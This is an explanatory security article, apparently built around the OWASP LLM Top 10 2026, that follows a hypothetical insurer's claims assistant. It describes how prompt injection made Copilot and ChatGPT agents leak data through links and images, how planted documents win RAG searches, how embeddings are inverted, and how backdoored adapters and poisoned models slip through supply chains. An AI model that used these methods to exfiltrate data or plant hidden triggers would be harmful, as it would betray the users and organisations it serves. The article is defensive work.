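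Similar methods had appeared before. *Trust No AI* describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link as invisible characters. The user had to click the link for the attack to work. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Willison (2025), commenting on the EchoLeak disclosure, wrote that a dozen products had already had the same kind of leak.

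Reddy and Gujral argue that strictly separating outside emails from internal documents in the context window could have blocked EchoLeak. For example, they describe tagging outside text and instructing the model never to follow commands inside the tags. Like Spotlighting, tagging would only have made the attack less likely to work. Excluding outside emails whenever Copilot draws on internal files would give much stronger protection, but Copilot then couldn't compare a supplier's email with the contract it refers to.

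The link filter checked the model's text for only one way of writing a link, so it missed the others. The browser acts on the HTML that the page produces from that text, where all the Markdown ways of writing a link end up in the same form. A filter that checks the finished HTML therefore doesn't need to recognize each of them.

### SearchLeak, a year later

In June 2026, the security company Varonis published a similar attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. If an employee clicked the link, Copilot searched their mailbox, took the title of an email and put it into the address of an image. The title can be enough for an attacker because some services put security codes there.

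Microsoft defended against HTML in Copilot's answers by wrapping each answer in a code block so that the browser would display it as text. But Copilot did this only after it had finished the answer, and the browser displayed the answer piece by piece as it arrived. The browser requested the image as soon as it received the tag, which sent the data before the defence took effect.

The CSP then failed much as it did in EchoLeak. It allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search fetched any address included in a request. Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, critical and has fixed it. Varonis does not mention any attacks on customers.

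Varonis advises developers to neutralise output when the page displays it. For the claims assistant, the simplest way is to have the chat page insert each streamed piece as plain text and add formatting only after the link rules have run on the complete answer. Varonis also recommends checking the CSP for permitted sites that fetch URLs on request. An insurer could easily have this problem if its CSP allows its cloud provider's entire domain because its logo is stored there.

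A CSP can't help if no browser is involved. ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, also started with hidden instructions in an email. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the agent itself visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers, so the request might not appear in the records of the user's browser or company network. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The safeguard for such an agent is the one the table gives for URL fetchers, a list of permitted addresses, but a short list is hardly workable for web research.

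### Why the entry fell to tenth place

Improper Output Handling dropped from fifth place in 2025 to tenth in 2026, the largest fall on the list, but its scope grew. Invicti reports that the entry now explicitly covers terminals and programming tools that interpret escape codes, and chat programs that automatically fetch URLs in an answer. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both relied on automatic fetching.

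Patel says the entry fell because the ones above it became more urgent. HackerDNA says OWASP moved it down because developers understand the problem and can fix it with existing encoding and validation methods, which isn't true of prompt injection. The two explanations are compatible, and practitioners may well have voted with both in mind.

Each known flaw in output handling has a known fix, but keeping them all fixed is harder, as Microsoft's experience suggests. Copilot had the right kinds of safeguards, yet researchers still found gaps: an unusual way to write a link, a delay of a few seconds, and two helpful services on Microsoft's own list of permitted sites. An insurer with one simple chat page has far fewer such gaps to look for, and in that sense the low ranking suits it better than it suits Microsoft.

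### Insecure code from coding assistants

The 2026 entry also covers insecure code that a model writes. In this case, the model's output becomes part of the organisation's own software. In its earlier entry, OWASP warns that generated code may expose sensitive information, handle data insecurely or contain vulnerabilities such as SQL injection.

Suppose a programmer at the insurer asks a coding assistant for a function that finds customers by surname, and the assistant pastes the surname directly into the SQL command. The function works for ordinary surnames, so it passes the tests. The assistant can make this mistake without a prompt injection attack, because models learn from public code that contains it. A bad answer in the chat affects one policyholder, but this function could remain in use for years.

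OWASP gives no rate for such flaws, and an average would be a rough guide at best, because the rate depends on the model, the task and what the programmer asked for. The number of flaws also depends on how much code is produced. Suppose the insurer's programmers used to write 10,000 lines a month, with five security flaws. With an assistant, they produce 30,000 lines a month, with three flaws in every 10,000. The code has fewer flaws per line, but the insurer now gets nine new flaws a month instead of five, and its reviewers have three times as much code to read.

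The insurer can measure this by running the same security scanner over changes written with and without the assistant. Scanners are good at finding a surname pasted into SQL but much worse at detecting that a query lacks the customer number, because the code is valid and only someone who knows the business can tell that it is wrong. Reviewers should therefore spend their time on permissions and data access and leave the familiar patterns to the scanner. The tests should include awkward input, such as names with apostrophes like O'Brien.

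### Invented package names

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made components that they download by name from public registries. A coding assistant sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. The name usually sounds right because the model composes it from words in real package names.

Normally the download fails and the programmer looks for something else. But an attacker can register the invented name and publish malware under it, and the next programmer who follows the same advice will install it. This is called slopsquatting. HackerDNA reports that OWASP's 2026 edition places it under Supply Chain and says that coding assistants invent plausible names "at scale", though it gives no figures. OWASP's 2025 entry cites coverage by the news site The Register of developers downloading packages that a model had made up.

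How often an assistant repeats an invented package name matters more to an attacker than how often it invents one. Suppose an assistant invents a package in one of every 1,000 answers and gives a million answers a month. If the name is different each time, the attacker would have to guess 1,000 names to reach 1,000 programmers. If the name is always the same, the attacker can find it by asking the assistant ordinary programming questions, then register it once to reach all 1,000.

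Checking that the package exists is therefore not enough, because a successful attack starts with the attacker publishing a package under the invented name. The insurer's programmers should check when the package first appeared, who maintains it and whether it is listed on the project's own website. A company registry that contains only approved packages is more reliable, because trying to install an invented package from it fails. This restriction is more important for a coding agent than for a person, because the agent may install and run a package before anyone has read its name.

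### Misinformation and wrong actions

Every safeguard in the table can work while the assistant tells a policyholder something false. For example, the sentence "Your claim is fully approved" contains no code, links or control characters, but if it is wrong, it falls under Misinformation (LLM07:2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that the causes of misinformation include hallucinations (statements a model makes up), ambiguous prompts and biased data. A true answer can also be unsafe if it includes a script.

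The error does more damage when software acts on it. Suppose the insurer uses a model to fill in the "cause" field on new claims, and the policy doesn't cover leaks that developed slowly. The plumber who inspected the flooded kitchen wrote, "I found no sign of a long-standing leak." The following could then happen:

1. The model misreads the sentence and enters "gradual leak" as the cause.
2. The code accepts the value, because "gradual leak" is on the list of permitted causes.
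3. A rule that the insurer wrote years ago rejects all claims with that cause.
4. The claims assistant reads the record and explains the rejection to the policyholder, politely and accurately.
5. The policyholder complains, and a model that summarises complaints for staff reports that the claim record supports the rejection.

After the first step, nothing in the record shows that a model guessed the cause, so a claims handler will probably assume that a colleague or a surveyor entered it. Long chains of steps also give errors more chances to occur. If each of five steps is right 98% of the time, with independent errors that no later step corrects, the whole chain is right about 90% of the time.

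OWASP recommends grounding outputs in authoritative and current sources and verifying claims before acting on them. For the insurer, several checks would follow from that:

- **Take facts from the database.** The code can insert the claim's status, amounts and dates into an answer, so that the model writes only the explanation around them. The assistant then can't announce an approval that the database doesn't contain.
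- **Require a quotation.** The model has to supply the passage that supports its answer, and the code checks that the passage is in the document. It should demand whole sentences. In the example, the words "a long-standing leak" really are in the plumber's report.
- **Record where a value came from.** If the field says "gradual leak, extracted by a model, unconfirmed", the rejection rule can ignore it until a person has confirmed it.
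- **Accept "not stated" as an answer.** A model that must choose one of six causes will choose one, even when the report doesn't mention any.
- **Check again from the original document.** A second model that reads the plumber's report may notice the mistake. One that reads only the claim record can't.

The insurer doesn't need all of these safeguards for every answer. If the assistant gets the opening hours wrong, a customer wastes a trip. But a rejected claim could leave a family without a kitchen, so a person should read the plumber's report before the rejection letter goes out.

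Grounding also doesn't catch errors in the source. If the plumber's report states that the insurer has approved the claim in full, an answer that repeats this would pass a check against the report. The code therefore has to treat the report as evidence only about the pipes, and rely only on the claims database for what the insurer has approved.

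## Protecting confidential data, hidden instructions and document search

An accurate answer with no code or links can still do harm if it reveals the flooded-kitchen claim to the neighbour. OWASP calls this Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02:2026). According to Respan, the classification and redaction rules for the final answer should also apply to tool arguments, reasoning text, retrieved passages, logs and embeddings.

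### Where one customer's data goes

Suppose the owner of the flooded kitchen writes, "I couldn't move the cupboards because I had a back operation in March. Please pay the money into my new account," and adds the account number. The assistant needs neither detail to explain why the insurer cut the claim, but copies may end up in all of these places:

| Place | How the data gets there or leaks | Safeguards |
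|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The code sends the whole message to the model | Ask for bank details in a separate form that bypasses the model; redact account numbers |
| Records and passages | The database tool returns the full claim file, including medical notes | Return only the fields the answer needs, and only for the signed-in customer |
| Tool arguments | The model mentions the operation when it books a repair with an outside firm | Give the booking tool fields for a claim number and a date, but none for free text |
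| Reasoning text | The model repeats the health details in its working, even if the answer omits them | Keep this text on the server, and delete it within days or don't store it |
| Logs | A log of the whole context window copies everything above | Log document and claim numbers instead of text; restrict who can read any full text |
| Caches | The application reuses one customer's answer for another's similar question | Share only answers to general questions; keep the rest separate for each customer and delete them soon |
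| Embeddings | The index keeps a letter's embedding after staff delete the letter | Delete both together, and apply the letter's access rules to both |

Collecting less is the most reliable of these safeguards, because a medical note that the database tool never returns can't leak from any later step. Redaction is less reliable because it has to find the sensitive text first. Account numbers have a fixed format, so a simple rule can find most of them. The code can replace each one with a label such as ACCOUNT-1, let the model use the label in its answer, and restore the number for display. If the rule catches 98% of account numbers and customers type 5,000 a month, 100 still reach the model.

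Health details are harder to redact because they have no fixed format. A classifier might detect "back operation" but miss "I've been off my feet since March". Sometimes the details can't be removed, because the assistant can't explain a decision about an injury claim without mentioning the injury.

A retention limit reduces how much a thief can take at once. If the assistant has 2,000 conversations a day, a 30-day log holds 60,000 of them and a one-year log holds 730,000. But the insurer may discover an attack months later and need old records to see which customers it affected. The insurer could keep the full text for 30 days and keep for a year a record of which documents the assistant read and which addresses it emailed.

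Caches can leak confidential data and are easy to overlook. A semantic cache stores answers and reuses them when a new question has a similar embedding. If two customers ask "Why did you cut my claim?", the second may receive the first one's answer without the code checking the second customer's permissions.

Many leaks happen without an attack. HackerDNA says the typical case is a search system connected to a drive that is shared too widely. The insurer can prevent some of these leaks by having someone approve each folder before the indexing program reads it.

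### What the providers store

AWS, Microsoft and Google have all told business customers that they don't train foundation models on prompts sent to their managed model services unless the customer permits it. Their storage rules differ more. In their 2025 documentation, AWS said that Bedrock did not store or log prompts and responses, while Microsoft said that it could keep some of them for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, although approved customers could opt out. Google said that it kept logs for abuse monitoring and also cached inputs and outputs for up to 24 hours, although customers could switch off the cache.

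These rules can change and can vary by model and feature. For example, a service that remembers conversations has to store them. The insurer should therefore check the current terms for the exact model and features it uses. The terms don't cover the insurer's own logs, which may hold the same text for much longer.

The training promise matters because models can memorise text. HackerDNA reports that OWASP cites a November 2023 attack in which researchers prompted OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo with repeated words and extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data for about $200. If the insurer fine-tuned a model on claim letters, any customer might be able to extract someone else's letter. Keeping the letters in a document index is safer, because the code can check permissions before each search and staff can delete a letter later.

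### Hidden instructions and tool descriptions

Invicti quotes OWASP's advice on Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08:2026), which is to assume that outsiders can discover an application's hidden context, including its instructions and tool descriptions. Under this advice, the insurer would treat none of that text as secret, even though it might like to keep it private.

This is a sensible assumption because the model has to read its instructions to follow them, and it can repeat anything it reads. The insurer can tell the model never to reveal its instructions, but that is only one more instruction for an attacker to overcome. A filter could check answers for the exact wording, but it would miss a translation or a summary.

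An attacker may not need the wording of the instructions. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the previous edition, notes that people can work out many of an application's restrictions by using it and watching the results. Suppose the insurer's instructions tell the assistant to approve small repairs itself and send larger ones to staff, with a limit somewhere below £10,000. A policyholder could ask about a £5,000 repair, then £2,500 or £7,500 depending on the answer, and so on. Each question halves the range, so 14 questions are enough to find the limit to the nearest pound.

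The harm from exposing hidden context depends on what it contains. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes a customer service chatbot instructed to send customers with the tier ID GOLD_42A to a premium service. An attacker who extracts the instructions can claim to have that ID. The underlying flaw is that the model decides who gets the premium service based on what a customer types.

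The claims assistant could have the same weakness if the insurer's staff also used it. Here are two ways to protect full claim files, one in the prompt and one in the code:

```
Prompt:  Only show the full claim file to claims handlers.

Code:    IF session.role is not "claims_handler"
             refuse read_full_file
```

A policyholder who reads the prompt learns which role to claim, and the model may accept that role. If code checks the role instead, reading the code wouldn't help the policyholder, because the code gets the role from the sign-in system.

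Passwords and API keys can get into the context window by accident. A developer might put a key in a tool's description so that the model can include it in each call. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* warns that this produces no error or log entry to alert the developer. The orchestration code should instead add the key after the model has written the tool call. If a key has already been in a prompt, the developer should replace it, because copies may remain in logs.

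A leaked tool description can help an attacker even if it contains no key, because the names of the tools and their parameters can be used to write a more precise injection. SecureFlag recommends showing the model only the tools and parameters that each task needs, and leaving role names and permission rules out of the descriptions. It also suggests rate limits to slow probing, though 14 questions about repair costs would look fairly normal.

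The insurer can check its prompt by asking what would happen if a newspaper printed it. Rules about tone and answer length would cause no trouble, but rules for detecting fraud would lose much of their value once fraudsters knew them. The fraud rules belong in a separate program that examines claims after the conversation, so that the assistant never reads them.

### How similarity search works

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns every text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, and Mistral's mistral-embed uses 1,024. One can think of an embedding as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. A common way to compare two arrows, called cosine similarity, is

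similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b).

A result of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. For example, if each embedding has only two numbers and each arrow has length 1, the policyholder's question could be (0.8, 0.6), the plumber's report (0.6, 0.8), a clause about water damage (1, 0), and the office's opening hours (−0.6, 0.8). The report scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The clause scores 0.80 and the opening hours score 0, so the index returns the report first.

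The calculation takes no account of who may read a passage, who wrote it or whether it is true. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09:2026) covers the resulting problems, many of which occur even when the documents contain no hostile instructions. The entry applies to semantic caches and agent memory as well as to RAG, because both can use the same kind of search.

### Filtering before or after the search

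Suppose an employee may read 10% of the documents in an index, and the application picks the five closest passages before it removes those the employee can't read. If each passage independently has a 10% chance of being readable, the chance that none of the five remain is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

The assistant would then answer without any documents more than half the time, even if the index contained a good passage that the employee could read. The application could retrieve more passages before filtering. It would need to retrieve 44 to cut the chance of having none left to 1%, and 50 to leave five readable passages on average.

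The problem is worse for the claims assistant. If 200,000 customers have ten letters each, the index holds two million letters, and each policyholder is allowed to read only ten. Under the same assumption, the top 1,000 results would include one of the policyholder's own letters for about one question in 200.

Real searches don't pick passages independently, which can make the right letters easier or harder to find. A question about a flooded kitchen will match letters from thousands of other customers with flooded kitchens, pushing the policyholder's own letters down the list. The search is more likely to find the right letters if the question includes an address or a surveyor's name.

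Filtering after the search can also reveal information about documents the user can't read. HackerDNA says similarity searches often run across the whole index before the application checks permissions, so the number of results, their scores and the response time can depend on other customers' documents. Suppose the page shows "5 results, 0 available to you" when there is a close match and nothing when there isn't. A policyholder's neighbour could search for the policyholder's name and "back operation" and learn from the count that a letter about the operation exists.

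The alternative is to filter first. The index stores each passage with the customer number it belongs to, and the search looks only at passages that the user may read:

```
allowed = passages WHERE customer_id = session.customer_id
                      OR visibility = "all customers"
results = five closest passages in allowed
```

The policyholder now gets five passages they are allowed to read whenever at least five exist, and other people's letters don't affect the scores or the count. Cyber Security News reports that OWASP's 2026 edition advises teams to authorise before retrieval. *OWASP LLM top 10*, a guide from the cloud security company Wiz, says standard chatbot interfaces don't pass users' permissions to the vector search, so organisations have to attach permissions to each document and apply them before ranking.

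Filtering first can slow the search or make it miss good matches. Large indexes save time by comparing the question with only a small, promising part of the collection, and the filter may remove nearly everything in that part. For a policyholder with ten letters, the simplest solution is to compare the question with every passage in them, which takes very little time.

The stored permissions can also go out of date. If a claims handler moves to another department on Monday but the index doesn't copy the new permissions until Friday, the handler can still search the old claims for four days. The insurer can reduce this risk by checking the five filtered results against the current permissions before the model reads them.

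Giving each customer a separate index is the strictest option. It would be unwieldy for 200,000 policyholders, but practical if the insurer ran the assistant for, say, three other insurers. According to SC Media, companies that share a vector database also risk getting inaccurate or outdated answers when their documents contradict each other.

These filters don't help if an attacker can get into the database without signing in properly. HackerDNA notes that OWASP cites conventional authentication flaws in two widely used products, Milvus (CVE-2025-64513) and RAGFlow (CVE-2025-69286). Both have a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

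### Recovering text from embeddings

An embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers, so a company might keep embeddings after deleting the letters and assume that it has removed the personal data. But researchers can often reconstruct the text. In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced a method called vec2text, which works roughly like this:

1. A model reads the stolen embedding and guesses the text.
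2. The attacker runs the guess through the same embedding model that the victim used.
3. A second model compares the two embeddings and revises the guess.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the embeddings stop getting closer.

In its best reported setting, vec2text recovered 92% of texts exactly when they were 32 tokens long, or roughly two dozen English words.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted the method to newer commercial embedding models. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories and allowed up to five rounds of correction. The table gives the share of texts in two of the categories that were recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. GTR-base is an older open model they included for comparison.

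| Text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |

Many of the other guesses were close. With every model, ordinary prose averaged above 87 out of 100 on a measure of similarity in meaning. Short pieces of code were harder to recover.

The health result is worrying for an insurer but easy to overstate. The texts were chatbot requests containing words such as "symptom" or "hospital", not medical records, and many may have begun with the same few words. The researchers didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, which matter most in a claim file. They also trained each attack only once, so a second run might give somewhat different figures. The results aren't directly comparable with the earlier 92% because the texts and settings differed.

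Longer passages probably give the insurer some protection. A passage from a surveyor's report may be 1,500 characters long, but its embedding contains no more numbers than the embedding of a single sentence. Notes in an assistant's memory are more exposed because they can be very short. For example, "Customer had a back operation in March" is shorter than any text in the test.

A fairly ordinary criminal group could carry out the attack. Elaasar and Lopes trained it against text-embedding-3-small in about 62 hours on five workstation graphics cards, using public web passages. The attacker also has to obtain the stored embeddings and know which model produced them.

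Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two of them:

- **ALGEN** (Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a text generator on the attacker's own embedding model. It then uses a small number of leaked embeddings to learn how to convert the victim's embeddings into the attacker's format.
- **Zero2Text** (Kim and colleagues, 2026) needs no training and no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. A language model suggests sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings come closest to the stolen one.

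Both attacks still require sending texts to the victim's embedding model, which is easy if the model is a commercial service. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reviews attacks that avoid this by applying what was learned from one embedding model to another. It also describes an attack that combines several related search results, so splitting a letter into passages doesn't necessarily hide its contents.

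One defence is to add random noise to each embedding. Noise makes the text harder to recover, but the search relies on the same numbers, so too much of it also makes the search return the wrong passages. Another proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that this has no effect in practice, because dividing an embedding by its length removes the secret number:

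(c × e) / (length of c × e) = e / (length of e), for any positive c.

The attacker recovers the original direction without knowing c. For now, the insurer's best protection is to guard embeddings as carefully as the letters they represent, which includes encrypting them with its keys and deleting them when it deletes the letters.

### Documents planted to win a search

An attacker who can add a document to the index can write it so that it ranks high in search results. The simplest way is to begin a passage with a question that a customer is likely to ask, then follow it with false information. The passage's embedding will then be close to that of the customer's question, often closer than the embedding of a genuine policy clause written in legal language.

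Suppose the genuine clause about the excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays) scores 0.80 for the question "Do I have to pay an excess for water damage?" A fraudster submits a letter with five passages that each reword the question and answer no. If all five score above 0.80 and the application retrieves the five highest-scoring passages, the model receives only the false ones. A filter for prompt injection would not flag the letter, because it contains no instructions.

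In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues added five false passages for each question they targeted to collections with millions of texts, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The size of the collection offered little protection because the false passages only had to rank above the few genuine ones closest to that question.

The experiment probably overstates the risk to a typical company. The researchers knew the exact questions in advance, whereas a real attacker has to guess them. They also added the passages directly to the collection, which many companies don't let strangers do. But customers' questions about an excess are easy to guess, and the insurer accepts letters from anyone with a claim.

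The permission filter limits the damage considerably. If the search returns a letter only to the customer whose claim it belongs to, the fraudster's passages can't reach anyone else. The insurer can add further protection in how it chooses passages:

- Search the policy wordings and the claimants' letters separately, and reserve some of the five places for each.
- Accept no more than one or two passages from the same document.
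- Label each passage with its source, and take policy terms only from documents that the insurer wrote.
- Review any letter that ranks highly for many unrelated questions.

With three places reserved for policy wordings, the genuine clause would reach the model however well the fraudster wrote the letter. The model would still have to decide which passage to believe, so the label matters too. These measures don't help if someone alters the policy wordings themselves, and the insurer should restrict who can edit them. (Poisoned training data, which changes the model itself, belongs to the next section.)

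### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who can watch a network, such as an internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can't read encrypted messages but can see their size and timing. Web encryption usually adds a constant amount to each message, so

encrypted size = original size + constant.

When a model streams its answer in small pieces, an observer of the encrypted traffic sees a sequence of sizes and delays. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether that sequence reveals the topic of the question. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart from the encrypted traffic alone.

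For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target questions it finds with how many of its alarms are correct. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%), possibly because these models send more text in each piece.

The researchers also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could identify 5% to 20% of those conversations without any false alarms. This projection is uncertain because the test used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions. A classifier could raise no false alarms on that many questions and still have a true false-alarm rate of one in 4,000. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would produce two or three false alarms, and the observer would probably miss the one conversation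 about money laundering. The study also tested only one topic.

Even so, other researchers had already found several related leaks, which McDonald and Bar Or summarise:

- Weiss and colleagues inferred the length of each token from the size of each encrypted piece, then used a language model to reconstruct plausible answers.
- Carlini and Nasr measured small delays caused by methods that speed up text generation, which could reveal properties of a conversation.
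- Zhang and colleagues estimated the length of an answer from the total response time. The length could reveal, for example, the language of a translation.
- Zheng and colleagues exploited shared caches. If a guessed prompt gets an unusually fast response, someone else may have sent the same text recently.

Whisper Leak tested three defences: adding random padding, sending several tokens together, and inserting extra packets. Each weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely. After the problem was reported, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random text of varying length to each streamed piece, and Mistral made a similar change. Microsoft tested its fix on Azure and concluded that the attack was no longer a practical risk.

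The provider's padding may not protect the insurer's customers, because it covers only the connection between the model service and the insurer's orchestration code. The code discards the padding and streams the text to the policyholder's browser over a second connection. Unless the insurer adds its own padding, an observer on the café's Wi-Fi sees the original pattern. A private endpoint doesn't help, because it also covers only the first connection.

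The insurer could instead send each answer all at once, which hides the sequence of pieces but makes the policyholder wait longer. The total length would still be visible, and a rejected claim may need a longer explanation than an approved one. Padding every answer to the next multiple of 2,000 characters would make a 600-character approval and a 1,900-character rejection look the same size, with almost no overhead. The padding should be random characters, because many web servers compress pages before encrypting them and would shrink a long run of spaces to almost nothing.

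## Models, data and code from outside suppliers

The insurer's permission checks and padding work only if its code runs as written, and much of that code comes from outside libraries. A malicious library could copy a claim file before any of these safeguards applied. OWASP covers this risk, along with the risks from outside models and training data, under Supply Chain (LLM04:2026).

The claims assistant calls a managed model, so the insurer never handles the model's files. Suppose that the insurer also wants to sort incoming letters by urgency, and runs a small open model on its own rented servers to do it. It would take at least five things from other people:

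| What the insurer takes | How a malicious version could get in | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Someone uploads an altered copy under a name that resembles the real publisher's | Compare the file with the hash or signature on the publisher's own site |
| Adapter (a small add-on that changes a model) | A stranger offers one that sorts letters well but also reacts to a secret phrase | Accept adapters only from known publishers, and test the model with and without them |
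| Libraries | An attacker steals a maintainer's credentials and publishes a new version | Install exact versions with recorded hashes, and wait some days before adopting new ones |
| Container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) | An attacker puts a different image behind a label such as "latest" | Request the image by its hash, and scan it for known flaws |
| MCP server | Its owner adds harmful code in an update or rewrites a tool's description | Fix the version, read the changes, and compare the tool list with an approved copy |

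The commonest kind of adapter uses a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves the base model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, as they are and adds a correction to some of them. If W is a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, the adapter stores two narrow tables, B and A, and the model calculates with

W + B × A.

If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. The files are therefore small and easy to share, but the correction affects every answer the model gives. Checking the base model's hash would not reveal a malicious adapter.

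Respan points out that attackers could also tamper with models on sites that merge them or convert them between formats. Conversion changes the file, so its hash no longer matches the original publisher's even if nobody has tampered with it. The insurer could avoid this problem by downloading the original and converting it itself.

Outside MCP servers carry a different risk because their code keeps running on live data. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark had worked properly through several versions, until an update made it send a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The recipient rule from the section on tools would not have stopped this, because the orchestration code checks the call before the server adds the extra recipient. If an MCP server runs on the supplier's computers, the insurer has no file to hash,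 and the supplier can change the server at any time.

### Model files that run code when loaded

Many older model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call almost any Python function. Opening a malicious file can therefore start a program with all the permissions of the person or server that opened it, even before the model processes any input.

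Scanners look for suspicious function calls in pickle files, but an attacker can search for a harmful function that the scanner doesn't list. PyTorch, the most popular software for building models, now refuses most function calls by default when it loads a file. In versions before 2.6, a flaw in that setting (CVE-2025-32434) let a crafted file run code.

The safetensors format removes the instructions. A file begins with a list of the name, size and position of each table, and the rest is plain numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and does not need to call any function named in the file.

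This protects only the loading of the weights. Some models come with Python files that run if a developer sets an option to trust them. A model may also come with a template that formats each conversation before the model reads it, and a tampered template could add an instruction to every prompt. Even if a file is safe to load, someone may have trained the model in it to misbehave.

### Hashes, signatures and AI bills of materials

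A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. With a good method such as SHA-256, changing one weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same fingerprint. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of the AI Exchange, recommends recording the hashes of approved weights after training and comparing them before each deployment and update. If the hashes match, the insurer is running the file it approved, but that file could already have been malicious when the insurer approved it.

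A digital signature links the hash to a publisher. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the publisher signed exactly this file, provided that nobody has stolen the private key and the customer has the right public key.

A signature doesn't show that a model behaves well. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to give the wrong name for the first man on the moon, called it PoisonGPT, and uploaded it under a name one letter away from the real publisher's. The model's score on a standard benchmark hardly changed, and SC Media cites it as a manipulated model that could pass tests while giving false answers. The lack of the real publisher's signature might have alerted a careful customer, but Mithril could have added a valid signature with its own key.

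An AI bill of materials lists the components of a system, such as its models, datasets, adapters and libraries, with their versions and suppliers. OWASP's *LLM05*, the supply chain entry from 2023, noted that ordinary software bills of materials did not yet cover models or datasets. CycloneDX, a common format for these lists, now has fields for both. The supplier issues the list, which may be incomplete or wrong, and a signature only shows who issued it. The list is most useful after an incident, when the insurer must quickly find out whether it uses an affected version of a component.

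### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library and gateway that lets developers call models from many providers through a single API. Attackers published two malicious versions of it when it had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Paganini (2026) in *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*. Paganini attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP, as does a UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) advisory issued a day later.

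LiteLLM's automated build process used Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers probably used this to obtain credentials for publishing the package, but that the investigation is still active. Integrity360, a security company, reports in *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) that between March 20 and 23 the attackers also spread a worm through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and compromised scripts belonging to another security scanner.

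The main events took place on March 24 (all times are UTC):

- **10:39:** The attackers published version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. The malicious code was in a file that belongs to the gateway.
- **10:52:** They published version 1.82.8, which added a file ending in ".pth". Python processes such files every time it starts, so the malware could run even in programs that never used LiteLLM.
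- **11:48:** Researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack because of a mistake in the malware. The ".pth" file set off an ever-growing number of processes, which crashed their system.
- **By 16:00:** LiteLLM's team and PyPI had deleted both versions, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026).

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which would put the quarantine at about 11:20. This is hard to reconcile with a discovery at 11:48, unless PyPI acted before FutureSearch understood what had happened. LiteLLM warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 may be affected, and an organisation checking its records should use this wider window.

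The malware collected passwords and keys, including cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, where developers often keep API keys. It encrypted them and sent them to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's own. Paganini says the malware also contained tools for spreading through Kubernetes, a system for running containers, and a backdoor that could fetch more malware later.

None of these accounts gives the number of victims. At 95 million downloads a month, an average 40 minutes would include about 88,000 downloads, but many of those would be automated repeats or requests for older versions. Agent frameworks and MCP servers often install LiteLLM as a dependency, so a developer who installed one of them that morning could have received the malicious version without choosing LiteLLM or seeing its name.

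LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine, because attackers could still use stolen keys after the package was deleted. It changed its maintainers' credentials, hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate and paused new releases. It also checked its last 20 versions against their source code, and the company Veria Labs independently reviewed the results. On March 30 it released version 1.83.0 through a rebuilt process with more separation between building and publishing.

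### Which checks would have worked

Pinning every dependency to a set version, including indirect ones, would have protected the insurer. LiteLLM's official container image did this, and LiteLLM says customers who ran the image were unaffected. A rule against adopting any release less than a week old would also have worked. But the rule would delay urgent security fixes by a week, so the insurer would need a quick way to make exceptions.

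A vulnerability scanner would have been little help that morning, because it compares installed versions with a list of known problems. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, now lists both versions, but someone had to discover the malware before the entry could be written.

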